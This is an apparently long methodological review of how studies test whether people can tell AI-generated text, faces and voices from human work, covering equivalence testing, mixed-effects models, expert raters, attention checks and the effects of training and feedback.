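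Prompts are easier to sample. To study ordinary use, a researcher could collect instructions from 50 people and generate a few texts from each, which would support a claim about prompts like theirs. To study deliberate deception, the researcher would instead search for the best prompt, as a forger would. If the researcher tries 20 prompts and keeps the one whose texts raters were worst at detecting, luck probably made those texts seem harder to detect than they are, so the claim should rest on a new test with new raters and texts.

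### An analysis that handles raters and texts together

A mixed-effects model estimates how much raters and texts vary and allows for both when it calculates the uncertainty of the result. It suits a crossed design, in which each rater judges many texts and each text goes to many raters. For single-item labels, one version is:

P(rater *i* labels text *j* "AI") = Φ(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ)

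Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion, as before, and *x*ⱼ is ½ for an AI text and −½ for a human one. The other terms are:

- *b*₀ is the average rater's leaning towards answering "AI".
- *b*₁ is the average rater's sensitivity, on the same kind of scale as d′.
- *u*ᵢ is how much more readily rater *i* answers "AI" than the average rater does.
- *w*ᵢ is how much better or worse than average rater *i* is at separating the sources.
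- *v*ⱼ is how machine-like text *j* seems compared with other texts from the same source.

The *b* terms are called fixed effects. The others are random effects, meaning the researcher treats the raters and texts as samples from larger populations. The researcher assumes that each random effect follows a normal curve and estimates its spread from the data, then checks whether the 90% interval for *b*₁ lies inside the equivalence margin.

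Leaving out a random effect means assuming that the corresponding variation is zero. Including *u*ᵢ but not *w*ᵢ allows some raters to be more suspicious than others but treats them all as equally skilled. Leaving out *v*ⱼ is the mistake that Clark described. A study with several prompts, or with several texts by each human author, also needs a term for prompt or author.

The margin must be on the same scale as the estimate. Because the model accounts separately for differences between texts, *b*₁ is larger than the d′ calculated from the pooled hit and false-alarm rates. If differences between texts make up 30% of the variation in raters' impressions, a *b*₁ of 0.30 corresponds to a pooled d′ of about 0.25. A researcher who sets the margin in terms of accuracy can avoid the problem by converting the model's estimates into expected accuracy for new raters and texts.

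The method doesn't help when a study has very few texts. Three stories give almost no information about how much stories vary in general, so software will either return a meaningless estimate of the spread or set it to zero. If it sets the spread to zero, the interval will be as narrow as if the researcher had ignored differences between texts.

### What three large studies can support

*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three studies of AI-written text. In it, 214 participants made 9,164 judgments on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them human and half AI-generated. After quality checks, 7,943 judgments were analysed, about 37 per participant and 16 per text. Participants were correct about 59% of the time, with a slight tendency to answer "human".

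If all the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would extend about one point on each side of 59%. With the same variation between raters and texts as in the planning examples, it would run from about 57% to 61%. Even with this generous allowance for variation, people in this study could tell AI texts from human ones slightly better than chance, by more than five points. The study would also have been large enough to show equivalence within a five-point margin if the participants had been guessing.

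Kalashnikova and colleagues' study had too few texts to show that people cannot tell AI output from human output within any individual genre. People identified texts in factual and structured formats more easily than texts in more complex genres, and accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. If the genres were equally represented, each had 50 texts, and the 95% interval for its accuracy would extend about five points on each side. Accuracy might be close to 50% in some genre, but showing that people cannot tell in that genre would require a new study with more texts.

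*Can Humans Detect AI?* provides less evidence than 1,999 independent comparisons would. Each of the 251 judges made about eight comparisons, so correlation within judges is a modest problem, with a design effect of 1.35 if the correlation is 0.05. The bigger problem is that only 21 people wrote the documents, 12 with the warning and nine without.

Judges picked the warned writer's document in 54.13% of comparisons, and the published p-value of 0.0002 was calculated as if all comparisons were independent. But one of the warned writers wrote both pieces without sending the chatbot any messages, and judges picked those two pieces in 133 of 178 comparisons. Without this writer, the figure falls to 52.11% (949 of 1,821), which is about half as far from chance. The p-value rises to about 0.07, even if the remaining comparisons are independent.

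This writer belongs in the analysis, since the warning may be why they didn't use the chatbot. The calculation shows how much the result can depend on one person in a group of 12. If each writer's two pieces seemed about equally human, the study in effect compares 12 writers with nine others. With a standard deviation of 12 points between writers, the standard error is about 5 points instead of 1.1. The 95% interval then runs from about 44% to 64%, roughly as wide as it would be with 100 independent comparisons.

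The study therefore no longer clearly shows that judges preferred the warned writers' work. It doesn't show equivalence either, because the 90% interval now extends to about 62%, and the margin of ±0.3 in d′ allows only about 58%. The study seemed to meet that margin easily when the comparisons were treated as independent.

The paper notes that the comparisons are clustered by judge and document, and its author plans a mixed-effects analysis. For now, it reports that the preference appears for essays both for and against remote work, and at different levels of confidence and reading speed. This is reassuring about the judges but much less so about the writers, because nearly all of them wrote one essay on each side, so an unusually human-seeming writer would affect both results in the same direction.

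*Turing-like tests for language and vision*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, is far larger than either, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges, or about 38 tests per judge. If the correlation between a judge's answers is 0.05, the design effect is about 2.8, so the tests are as informative as about 25,500 independent ones. The 95% interval for the average over these particular outputs would then extend about 0.6 points on each side, which is precise enough for a margin of one point.

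Most users of the research need a narrower result than an average across language and vision. Someone worried about AI-written messages, for example, needs the result for a particular system on a similar task. Even if each comparison kept the same design effect of 2.8, a margin of five points would take about 2,400 tests, so 72,191 tests would be enough for roughly 30 comparisons between a system and people on one task. Each comparison would also need at least 77 different outputs under the earlier assumption.

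Having many judges does even less to support a claim about AI systems in general. If accuracy varied between systems with a standard deviation of 10 points, a study would need to test about 1,500 systems to make the error from sampling systems as small as the error from sampling 1,916 judges.

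## Whose failure to tell counts?

A few raters may distinguish AI output from human output almost perfectly even when most cannot. A claim that "people cannot tell" therefore depends on which people the researchers tested. The difference is clearest for written text, where some editors and writers who regularly work with language models can recognise AI-written articles when other readers can only guess.

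### Five people who could tell

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI. Most were under 1,000 words. Half came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, the researchers gave a language model the title, subtitle and approximate length and had it write its own version. Readers saw the articles in batches of 60, without titles, and wrote a paragraph explaining each label. Nobody told them whether they were right.

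GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four of the first five readers either did not use language models or did not use them for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also labelled about 52% of the human ones "AI", which is close to guessing. They still rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The fifth reader edited AI-generated text every day and was right almost every time.

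Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth reader and found four. Together, the five experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged 3% or 4% of the human ones (the paper gives both figures). They then judged four more batches. In one, a model had paraphrased the AI articles sentence by sentence. In another, the researchers had given o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, a list of the clues the experts had used and told it to avoid them. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of AI articles caught, then the percentage of human articles wrongly flagged.

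| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 |
| Expert 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 |
| Expert 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| Expert 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Expert 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
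| Majority vote | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The majority vote was wrong about one article in 300. Only one automatic detector in the study, a commercial one, came close to matching that.

The first column slightly overstates the experts' accuracy, because the researchers used that batch to select them. The other four columns are a fairer test, and in those the experts caught about 86% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones, so their success was not luck.

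The paper's title claims more than this, since frequent use of ChatGPT was not enough to make someone an expert. Russell and colleagues tested ten more freelancers who often used language models and had a professional background in editing or writing. Each first judged five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five of the ten passed, and four of those then reached 90% on the full batch. If these ten were typical of such freelancers, the share who could do the same might be anywhere from 12% to 74%. There is even less evidence on non-experts. Four people made 240 judgments and were right about 52% of the time. Even if those judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from 46% to 59%.

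The skill can quickly become out of date, as Expert 3's results show. Expert 3 was right about every article in the Claude batch, then missed 25 of the 30 AI articles by o1-pro and all 30 in the final batch. Expert 3 had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Expert 2 relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and had never used Claude. In the Claude batch, Expert 2 wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles as AI.

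Five readers of American journalism are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but others have also done well. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues set out to find the upper limit of human detection. Their 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy on 16 datasets in nine languages.

The models that Russell and colleagues tested all date from 2024 and are several generations behind those of late 2026. No one seems to have published a similar test of experienced readers on current models. Current models still write in ways that a machine, at least, can recognise. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the company behind 971 of 973 texts. It is unknown whether an experienced editor could do anything similar.

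### Knowing the subject and knowing AI writing

Training in a subject such as surgery doesn't teach people how ChatGPT writes, so subject experts' failure to identify AI text is not strong evidence that nobody could, though researchers often treat it that way. Ramos's review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, includes 20 experienced oral surgeons who read full-length manuscripts in their own field and identified the author correctly 54% of the time. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that peer reviewers in human–computer interaction did not identify the authorship of abstracts significantly better than chance. Ramos's review also includes 63 university lecturers, who recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts in an academic style. That is a little over 60% accuracy in an equal mix, and a d′ of about 0.5, so the lecturers could tell to some extent. But they mistook more than a third of the human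 texts for AI, so they would be poor judges of misconduct.

Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, asked five educators and researchers in medical simulation to judge whether introductions to articles in their field were fully human, fully AI, or one of three mixtures in between. The raters were right 19% of the time, while guessing among the five answers would give 20%. Part of the difficulty came from the categories, because ChatGPT had only been asked to check spelling and punctuation in the most lightly edited texts, and some of these may have differed from the originals by a few commas.

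The raters were right in only 8 of 31 judgments on the purely human and purely AI texts, excluding cases where they suspected a mixture. If the judgments were independent, guessing would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. Cheng and colleagues describe the overall result as consistent with guessing, but these raters may have noticed real differences and taken them as evidence for the wrong source. Their knowledge of medical simulation did not help them recognize which features were typical of AI.

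Subject knowledge can help when the AI gets the subject wrong or leaves out what a specialist would include. In one of the studies that Ramos lists, five medical professionals judged reports on spinal scans, and the non-specialists among them had the most trouble recognising the AI reports. With only five readers, the study is weak evidence at best.

Some small panels of subject experts have done very well, though not always because of their expertise. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, Bulla, Scocco and colleagues (2025) had two eye specialists judge answers to patients' questions from a Brazilian YouTube channel. The specialists identified the source correctly 83.1% of the time, but they could have used clues that required no knowledge of eyes. The typical human answer was 47 words long, while the chatbots' typical answers ranged from about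 98 to 240 words, and one human answer asked the patient to share the channel's videos.

Ramos's two admissions raters could clearly recognise AI-written statements, with 97% and 99% accuracy. The review also includes two expert poets who both picked out an AI-generated poem, but this is much weaker evidence, because if each had to choose between only two poems, both would be right a quarter of the time by guessing.

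A small panel can therefore refute the claim that nobody can tell, if each rater judges enough items, but it gives very little evidence about how common the ability is. If two out of two randomly chosen raters succeed, the share of similar people who could do so might be anywhere from 16% to 100%. If five out of five fail, as many as half of similar people might still succeed.

To separate the two kinds of expertise, a study would need four groups of raters: people with subject knowledge, people with experience with AI text, people with both and people with neither. All four groups would judge the same texts, matched for length and format.

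### What an average can hide

Suppose that 5% of raters are right 95% of the time and everyone else guesses. The average accuracy is:

0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 50% ≈ 52.3%

A large enough study of these raters would find their average accuracy equivalent to chance within a margin of five percentage points, even though one rater in 20 could tell AI output from human output almost perfectly. The share of such experts could rise to 11% before average accuracy reached 55%, the edge of that margin.

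Large samples don't remove this problem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy. This is good evidence about the average participant, but the average would also be 52% if about 4% of participants were 95% accurate and the rest were guessing. In that case, there would be nearly 200 experts among the 4,600.

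An average can also hide people who are consistently wrong. *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025) reports that participants in Miller and colleagues' study of hyperrealism had an average d′ of −0.49, but individual scores ran from about −2 to about 2. A rater with no bias would be right about 84% of the time with a d′ of 2 and about 16% of the time with a d′ of −2.

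In Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026), Gauthier says the general message that people cannot recognise AI images is misleading because "what you have is a distribution of people". To support her objection, researchers have to show that the people with the best scores are better at recognising AI images and not just luckier.

### How to find the raters who can tell

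The first step is to report a score for each rater. Ramos found that most studies in the review gave only the overall share of correct answers, so readers cannot tell whether a few raters did much better than the others.

Each rater also has to judge enough items that a high score is unlikely to be luck. In the study of Hebrew poetry, 50 readers judged six poems each. If all of them were guessing, there would be about an even chance that at least one would get all six right. With 20 items, a guesser has only about a 0.1% chance of getting 17 or more right, while someone with 95% accuracy has a 98% chance.

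The next step is to retest the best raters on new items. Suppose 400 people judge 20 items each, and 5% of them are 95% accurate and the rest guess. If the researchers invite back everyone who scored at least 16, they can expect to get all or nearly all of the 20 experts, along with about two lucky guessers. A second test with 60 new items would easily separate the two groups. Without a retest, the highest scores in a study exaggerate how good the best raters are.

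Chow and colleagues showed by retesting people that some are consistently better at recognising AI faces. Their test had 75 pairs of faces, one real and one from StyleGAN, an older image generator. Participants saw each pair for 1.5 seconds and chose the real face, with no feedback. Of the 250 people in the first study, 100 repeated the test a week later. The correlation between their two scores was 0.70, or 0.88 after the researchers corrected for measurement error. A correlation of 0 would mean that the first score did not help predict the second.

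In their second study, 250 other people took a 60-pair version and averaged 64.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Some of that variation is luck, but given the test's reliability, people's true accuracies probably had a standard deviation of eight or nine points, which puts about two-thirds of them between 56% and 73%. If true accuracies followed a normal curve, about one person in 25 would be more than 80% accurate at this viewing speed.

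Neither experience with AI nor intelligence predicted these scores. For experience, the data favoured no correlation over some correlation by about 12 to 1. The best predictor was a general ability to distinguish similar-looking objects, which Chow and colleagues measured with tests involving invented shapes. It accounted for about a fifth of the differences between people after correcting for measurement error. For text, by contrast, experience appeared to matter a great deal. One possible reason is that an editor who works with ChatGPT sees its style for hours and knows who wrote what, whereas someone who uses AI every day may rarely study AI faces. The questionnaire also had only seven questions, none specifically about faces.

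Chow and colleagues chose StyleGAN because people score too close to chance on newer AI-generated faces for individual differences to show up. They also kept the pairs that best separated strong from weak participants. Their results show that the skill can be stable, but they don't show how many people would have it with current images. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent and predicted by object recognition ability* (Gauthier, 2026) has since extended the work to faces made with ChatGPT-4o.

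People with an exceptional memory for faces, known as super-recognisers, also do better than most. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found that 36 super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15%, but a group of motivated, higher-performing volunteers by only 7%. A panel of ordinary online volunteers may therefore understate what interested people could do, even without an exceptional memory for faces.

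### Estimating how common the skill is

A hierarchical model, which is a kind of mixed-effects model, can estimate how good each rater is likely to be. It starts from the fact that luck makes observed scores vary more than true ability does:

variance of true accuracy ≈ variance of observed scores − variance expected from luck

It then pulls each rater's score towards the group average, more strongly when each person judged only a few items. Suppose the group's average is 52%, true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one rater gets 16 out of 20 right (80%). The best estimate of that rater's true accuracy is only about 64%.

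This method can also provide evidence that a group with a low average contains few if any experts. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, 172 people judged 40 recordings each, half of real speakers and half of voice clones from Lavan and colleagues' study. They were right 54% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Luck alone would produce about 8, which leaves a standard deviation of only about 4 points in true accuracy. If 5% of the listeners had been 95% accurate, that 4 would have been about 10. The claim that people can barely recognise these clones therefore seems to hold for nearly all of these listeners.

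The same study compared people's scores for voices with their scores for AI faces and found a weak correlation of about 0.15 (p = 0.053). Its title presents this as evidence that the skill does not carry over from one to the other. But individual listeners' scores were so noisy that the correlation would have been only about 0.35 even if both tasks relied on exactly the same skill, so a moderate link is still possible. Until someone measures the link more precisely, researchers who need expert raters for voices should select them by testing them on voices.

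Most hierarchical models assume that ability follows a normal curve, which fits poorly if a panel consists of many guessers and a few experts. The model then attributes part of the experts' high scores to luck and underestimates their ability. A mixture model instead assumes two groups and estimates the size of each. If 5% of raters are 95% accurate and the rest guess, someone who gets 16 out of 20 right has about a 13% probability of being an expert. The probability is about 74% for a score of 17 and 98% for 18.

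Finding one expert takes far fewer people than measuring how common experts are. If 5% of people have the skill, a panel of five will include none of them 77% of the time, while a panel of 59 will include at least one 95% of the time. But if a study finds five experts among 100 raters, the true share is probably anywhere between 2% and 11%. Finding 20 among 400 narrows this to between 3% and 8%. These figures apply only to people like those in the sample, and a sample from a site that pays people to take surveys may include few professional editors.

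### Careless raters and automated ones

Raters who click through a study without paying attention push average accuracy towards 50%. If a fraction *q* of raters guess and the attentive ones have an accuracy of *A*, the expected average is:

50% + (1 − *q*)(*A* − 50%)

If attentive raters are right 56% of the time and a fifth of the panel guesses, the panel's average is 54.8%. The guessing brings the result within a five-point margin of chance, which makes it easier to claim that people cannot tell.

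Careless participants are common enough to affect results. Russell and colleagues cite earlier work in which workers on Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online tasks, supposedly read long texts in a few seconds. Russell and colleagues asked their own participants for written explanations partly to prevent this. Chow and colleagues included 12 very easy questions in their first study, such as telling a cartoon face from a photograph, and 32 of the first 250 participants got at least one wrong.

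In their supplemental information, Chow and colleagues compared results with and without participants who had failed any check. In the first study, object recognition explained 23% of the differences in people's ability to recognise AI faces when those participants were excluded, but 9% when they were included. In the second study, the figures were 16% and 14%. A modest number of careless raters can therefore hide most of a real pattern, but they don't always.

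Researchers should set the rules for excluding raters in advance and base them on these checks, not on accuracy. Removing people because they scored badly would make the panel look more skilled than it was. The study of faces and voices excluded 11 people who had given the same answers throughout both tasks. The researchers had not planned the exclusion, but they reported it and showed that it did not change their main conclusions.

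Raters who secretly use AI are harder to deal with, because they can distort the result in either direction. When Chow and colleagues showed ChatGPT-4o the 60 pairs of faces from their second study, it chose correctly 93% of the time, far more often than people did. A rater who passed the images to a chatbot would have looked like a human expert. Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge their articles. It identified all of the unedited GPT-4o articles, with 10% false alarms, but only 2 of the 30 that o1-pro had written to avoid the experts' clues. A rater who relied on GPT-4o would have seemed to be guessing on those 30.

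An AI agent could also complete an online study without a person. Attention checks offer little protection, because a capable model can recognise a cartoon or choose a particular answer when instructed. If 5% of the "people" in a panel were accurate AI agents and the rest guessed, the scores would look the same as if that 5% were human experts. The most useful precaution is to retest the highest scorers under supervision, so that researchers can see that a person is making the judgments without help. A researcher who claims that nobody in a panel could tell the difference needs some assurance that the low scores came from people who were trying.

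### Choosing the panel

A claim about the public, such as how many voters would recognise an AI-written news story, needs a sample that resembles the public, and average accuracy is the right measure. Even then, the average may not be the most important number. A fraudster who calls thousands of people needs to fool only a few, so a bank should also want to know how often the least able listeners are fooled. Age may matter, since one study in Ramos's review found that older adults were less likely to recognise photorealistic AI images, although Kalashnikova and colleagues found no effect of age for text.

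If the claim is about a profession, the raters should be people who do that job and have typical experience with AI. A journal that wants to know whether its reviewers can recognise AI-written manuscripts should test a sample of its own reviewers. Which results matter depends on how the journal would use their judgments. If each reviewer decides alone, the journal needs to know their average accuracy and the share of human authors they would wrongly accuse. If the editor can send every suspicious manuscript to the one colleague who is good at this, that colleague's accuracy matters more than the average.

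Supporting the claim that no one can tell AI output from human output requires the best raters available. For text, these would be editors and writers who work with the models being tested. Researchers should select them using one set of texts and test them on another. The raters should also vote as a group, because the experts in Russell and colleagues' study relied on different clues and corrected each other's mistakes. A failure by such a panel would be much stronger evidence than a failure by thousands of casual readers, but a single expert who repeatedly succeeded on new texts would refute the claim.

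## Would practice and feedback change the result?

Practice and feedback often change the result. In several experiments, people who could barely tell AI output from human output improved within an hour once they learned which items were AI. Most studies behind the claim that "people cannot tell" give raters no such feedback, so they measure how well people do with their present beliefs about AI. Saying that people "cannot" tell is a stronger claim, because it also covers how well they could do after some practice.

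Feedback matters most when raters share a wrong rule for telling AI from human output, because it can lead them to reverse that rule. The interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games might have improved a lot with feedback.

### Seventeen pairs of Czech texts

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of feedback on 254 native Czech speakers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts ranging from fiction to blogs and had it continue each one. They then paired about 100 words of GPT-4o's continuation with about 100 words of the original continuation. Each participant saw 17 pairs and said which passage in each was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how confident they were. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to learn the right answer after every pair or to see only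 their overall results at the end.

Participants without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, with a 95% interval from 52.0% to 58.7%. Those with feedback were right 65.1% of the time (62.4% to 67.8%). The BEAGLE study's margin of ±0.3 in d′ allows accuracy of up to about 58.4% in a forced choice. The group without feedback would just have passed as equivalent to chance by that standard, since its 90% interval runs from about 52.6% to 58.2%. The group with feedback would clearly have failed.

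The 65.1% is an average over a session in which people were still learning. Milička and colleagues estimate that each additional pair multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.05. If accuracy was 65% halfway through, it rose from roughly 55% on the first pair to 74% on the last. Scores for individual pairs vary around this trend because each is based on only about 127 answers per group. Without feedback, there was no significant trend.

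Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, but this was true in only about 30% of pairs. Someone who always chose the harder passage would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the feedback group's average. Feedback weakened the assumption but did not remove it. Participants without feedback also expected AI to write in a formal, static style, like that of an official document. Several of them were wrong on most pairs, a pattern that did not appear in the feedback group.

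People who often used language models did no better than others in either group, so the editors and writers who recognised AI articles without training must have had more than ordinary experience with chatbots.

Some of the improvement may be specific to this experiment. The researchers set GPT-4o to choose its most probable next word every time, which encourages repetition. In the paper's sample pair, the mushroom expert in the AI passage begins one sentence after another with "I love". The later pairs were new texts, so participants had not memorised the answers, but the same model wrote every AI passage with the same prompt and settings.

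### What confidence adds

In Milička and colleagues' study, participants who got no feedback were least accurate when they were most confident. When they rated their confidence 7 out of 7, they were right less than half the time. Pure guessing would have made them right half the time at every level of confidence, so they evidently noticed real differences between the passages but drew the wrong conclusions from them.

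Without feedback, the odds of a right answer fell by 13% with each step up the confidence scale (odds ratio 0.87). With feedback, they rose by 9% (odds ratio 1.09), but this rise is not statistically significant, so confident answers in the feedback group may not have been better than hesitant ones. The difference between the two groups is much clearer, at about three standard errors. Feedback changed when people felt sure, although average confidence was nearly the same in both groups (4.3 without feedback and 4.2 with it).

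This matters when a teacher suspects a student of using AI, because a teacher who is confident in a wrong rule may make a false accusation, while one who knows they can't tell AI writing from human writing will leave the student alone.

Training can also raise confidence more than accuracy. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether each of five short texts was written by a person or by GPT-3, an early language model. Workers who first did three practice texts, with the answers explained, chose "definitely human" or "definitely machine" 65% of the time, compared with 50% for workers without practice. Their accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% without practice.

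### Why training results differ

Clark and colleagues also tried written advice and side-by-side examples, which raised accuracy to 52% and 53%, but only the practice texts produced a significant gain. That gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. It would still have changed the result of an equivalence test with a margin of five points around chance. With about 1,950 judgments in each condition, the 90% interval for workers without training is roughly 48% to 52%, well inside the margin. With three practice texts, the interval is 53% to 57%, which extends beyond it.

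Most other training experiments have used pictures. *What you see is not what you get anymore* and other later papers describe a 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid in which 315 people judged faces without training, and another 219 first saw typical flaws in AI faces and then got feedback on every face. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary volunteers and super-recognisers had a five-minute version of the training, with examples of flaws and ten faces with feedback.

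In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues had their 45 participants rate about 100 faces, each labelled human or AI, on six qualities, including symmetry, expressiveness and memorability. Nobody told the participants how the two kinds of face differed on these qualities.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on spotting AI images, with 1,112 participants after exclusions. One lesson used ten images with feedback but no explanation. Another gave written tips, each with an AI image showing the error it described. The table gives their results as accuracy on an equal mix of real and AI images.

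| Material | Training | Guessing | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts by GPT-3 and people | Three practice texts, explained | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Single faces | Typical flaws, then feedback throughout | 50% | 48% | 59% |
| Pairs of faces, ordinary volunteers | Five minutes on flaws, with ten feedback trials | 50% | 42% | 48% |
| Pairs of faces, super-recognisers | The same five minutes | 50% | 54% | 64% |
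| One AI face among three | About an hour with labelled faces | 33% | 40% | 80% |
| Varied images | Ten images with feedback | 50% | 73% | 72% |
| Varied images | Illustrated tips | 50% | 73% | 77% |

The results for ordinary volunteers show that a score near chance can be misleading. When judging single faces, untrained volunteers had an average d′ of −0.49, because they took AI faces for real ones. Those with five minutes of training had a d′ of −0.07 (90% interval about −0.17 to 0.03). The trained group would easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.3, but its score probably reflects a wrong rule that training had only partly corrected. Super-recognisers had a d′ of 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it, so they also appeared to be guessing without training. The trained and untrained groups were made up of different people, which makes the comparison less precise but does not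 explain differences this large.

*People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, used faces from the same generator, StyleGAN3. Every participant improved with about an hour of practice, and several scored close to 100%. A separate group took the test twice without training, and their results ruled out familiarity with the test as the explanation. The two experiments used different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that people can learn much more about these faces than they did from five minutes of training on visible flaws. Dawel and colleagues credit the improvement to experience with labelled faces, which gave participants a chance to unlearn the habit of taking average-looking faces for real ones.

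Feedback alone did not help Geissler and colleagues' participants. They had only ten trials. The untrained group was also already right 73% of the time, so there may have been no shared mistake for feedback to correct. Participants saw one image at a time, whereas the Czech readers could look back at both passages with the answers shown. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors mattered.

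Some apparent learning is only a change in bias. Geissler and colleagues report that illustrated tips improved recognition of AI images by 13 percentage points, from 61% to 74%. But recognition of real images fell from 84% to 80%, so accuracy on an equal mix of real and AI images rose by less than five points. They had planned an equivalence test, with a five-point margin, to show that the tips did not make people more suspicious of real images. The interval for the drop, −1.3 to 9.2 points, was inconclusive, yet they counted the hypothesis as supported. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) also found that trained people rejected more real faces than untrained people did.

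Training doesn't always make people more suspicious of real images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 30-minute lesson in which an expert showed US intelligence analysts patterns in 50 AI images and seven real ones. Afterwards, the analysts were better at telling the two apart and called significantly fewer real photographs fake.

### Do the gains last and carry over?

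There is little evidence that the gains from training last. Geissler and colleagues tested people again after two weeks, and the group given illustrated tips recognised 68.4% of AI images, compared with 63.5% for the untrained group. The difference was not significant, but with about 130 people left in each group, this result is weak evidence that the benefit had disappeared. Dawel and colleagues found much larger gains but have not yet established how long they last.

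A new model is a harder test of what people have learned. Dawel and colleagues trained and tested people on a single generator, and they write that the clues may differ for other generators. The experienced reader who missed all 30 articles that o1-pro wrote to avoid experts' clues had learned a rule that worked on earlier models. People with no training have a similar problem. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) points out that many of the visual rules they rely on come from earlier, weaker systems.

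If training on one model's output does not help people recognise a new model's, they may still be able to learn with examples from the new model. A study of the new model has to supply those examples.

### How to test whether people can learn

To find out whether people can learn to tell AI output from human output, a study needs to let them practice with feedback and then give them a separate test. Only the scores from that test should count toward the result.

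1. Raters judge a first block of texts without feedback, which shows their present ability.
2. They practise on other texts and see the right answer after each. Another group judges the same texts without feedback, to separate the effect of feedback from that of mere exposure or tiredness.
3. The researchers plot accuracy against the amount of practice. This is the learning curve.
4. Once the curve has levelled off, raters judge a final block without feedback. Its texts are held out, meaning that they come from authors and prompts that nobody saw during practice.
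5. The researchers run the equivalence test on the final block only.

An average over the whole session could hide what raters learned. If raters guess on the first 40 texts and then get 60% of the last 20 right, their overall accuracy is 53.3%, which is within a five-point margin of chance, even though their accuracy on the last 20 is outside that margin.

Practice also has to go on long enough. A simple model of a learning curve is:

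*A*(*t*) = *A*(end) − [*A*(end) − *A*(start)] × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *A*(*t*) is accuracy after *t* practice items, and a larger *τ* means slower learning. If *τ* is 50 and accuracy rises from 50% toward a limit of 70%, it is only about 56% after 17 items and about 67% after 100. A researcher who stopped at 17 items would miss most of the gain.

Even if accuracy stays flat throughout an afternoon of practice, it may improve over weeks. A claim that people cannot tell the difference should therefore state how much practice they had, for example "after 200 texts with feedback". It also helps to train a second group on output from an older model that people are known to be able to recognise. If that group does not improve either, the training was probably at fault.

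The final block needs about as many judgments as any other equivalence test, but perhaps more raters. If some people learn much faster than others, the same person's answers will be more strongly correlated. If each rater judges 20 texts and the margin is five points, increasing the correlation from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the number of raters needed from 84 to 125.

The mix of texts matters too. Using JudgeGPT, Loth and colleagues report that participants became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 texts and less accurate after about 30, which they attribute to learning and then fatigue. But about 98% of their texts were machine-written, and another paper on the same platform, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), shows that participants' answers drifted towards "machine" early in the session. With that mix, growing suspicion would raise accuracy even if people learned nothing about how the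 texts differed. A forced choice, or an even mix scored with d′, avoids this problem. Possible fatigue is a reason to spread practice over several short sessions.

### When developers and writers adapt

Developers, like raters, can learn from feedback. They can test several models and prompts on a small group of people, then run the main study with those whose output the group didn't recognize as AI. Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt this way, as the best of five. Selecting individual outputs can also make detection harder. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which AI texts were especially hard to detect when a person had picked out the best ones.

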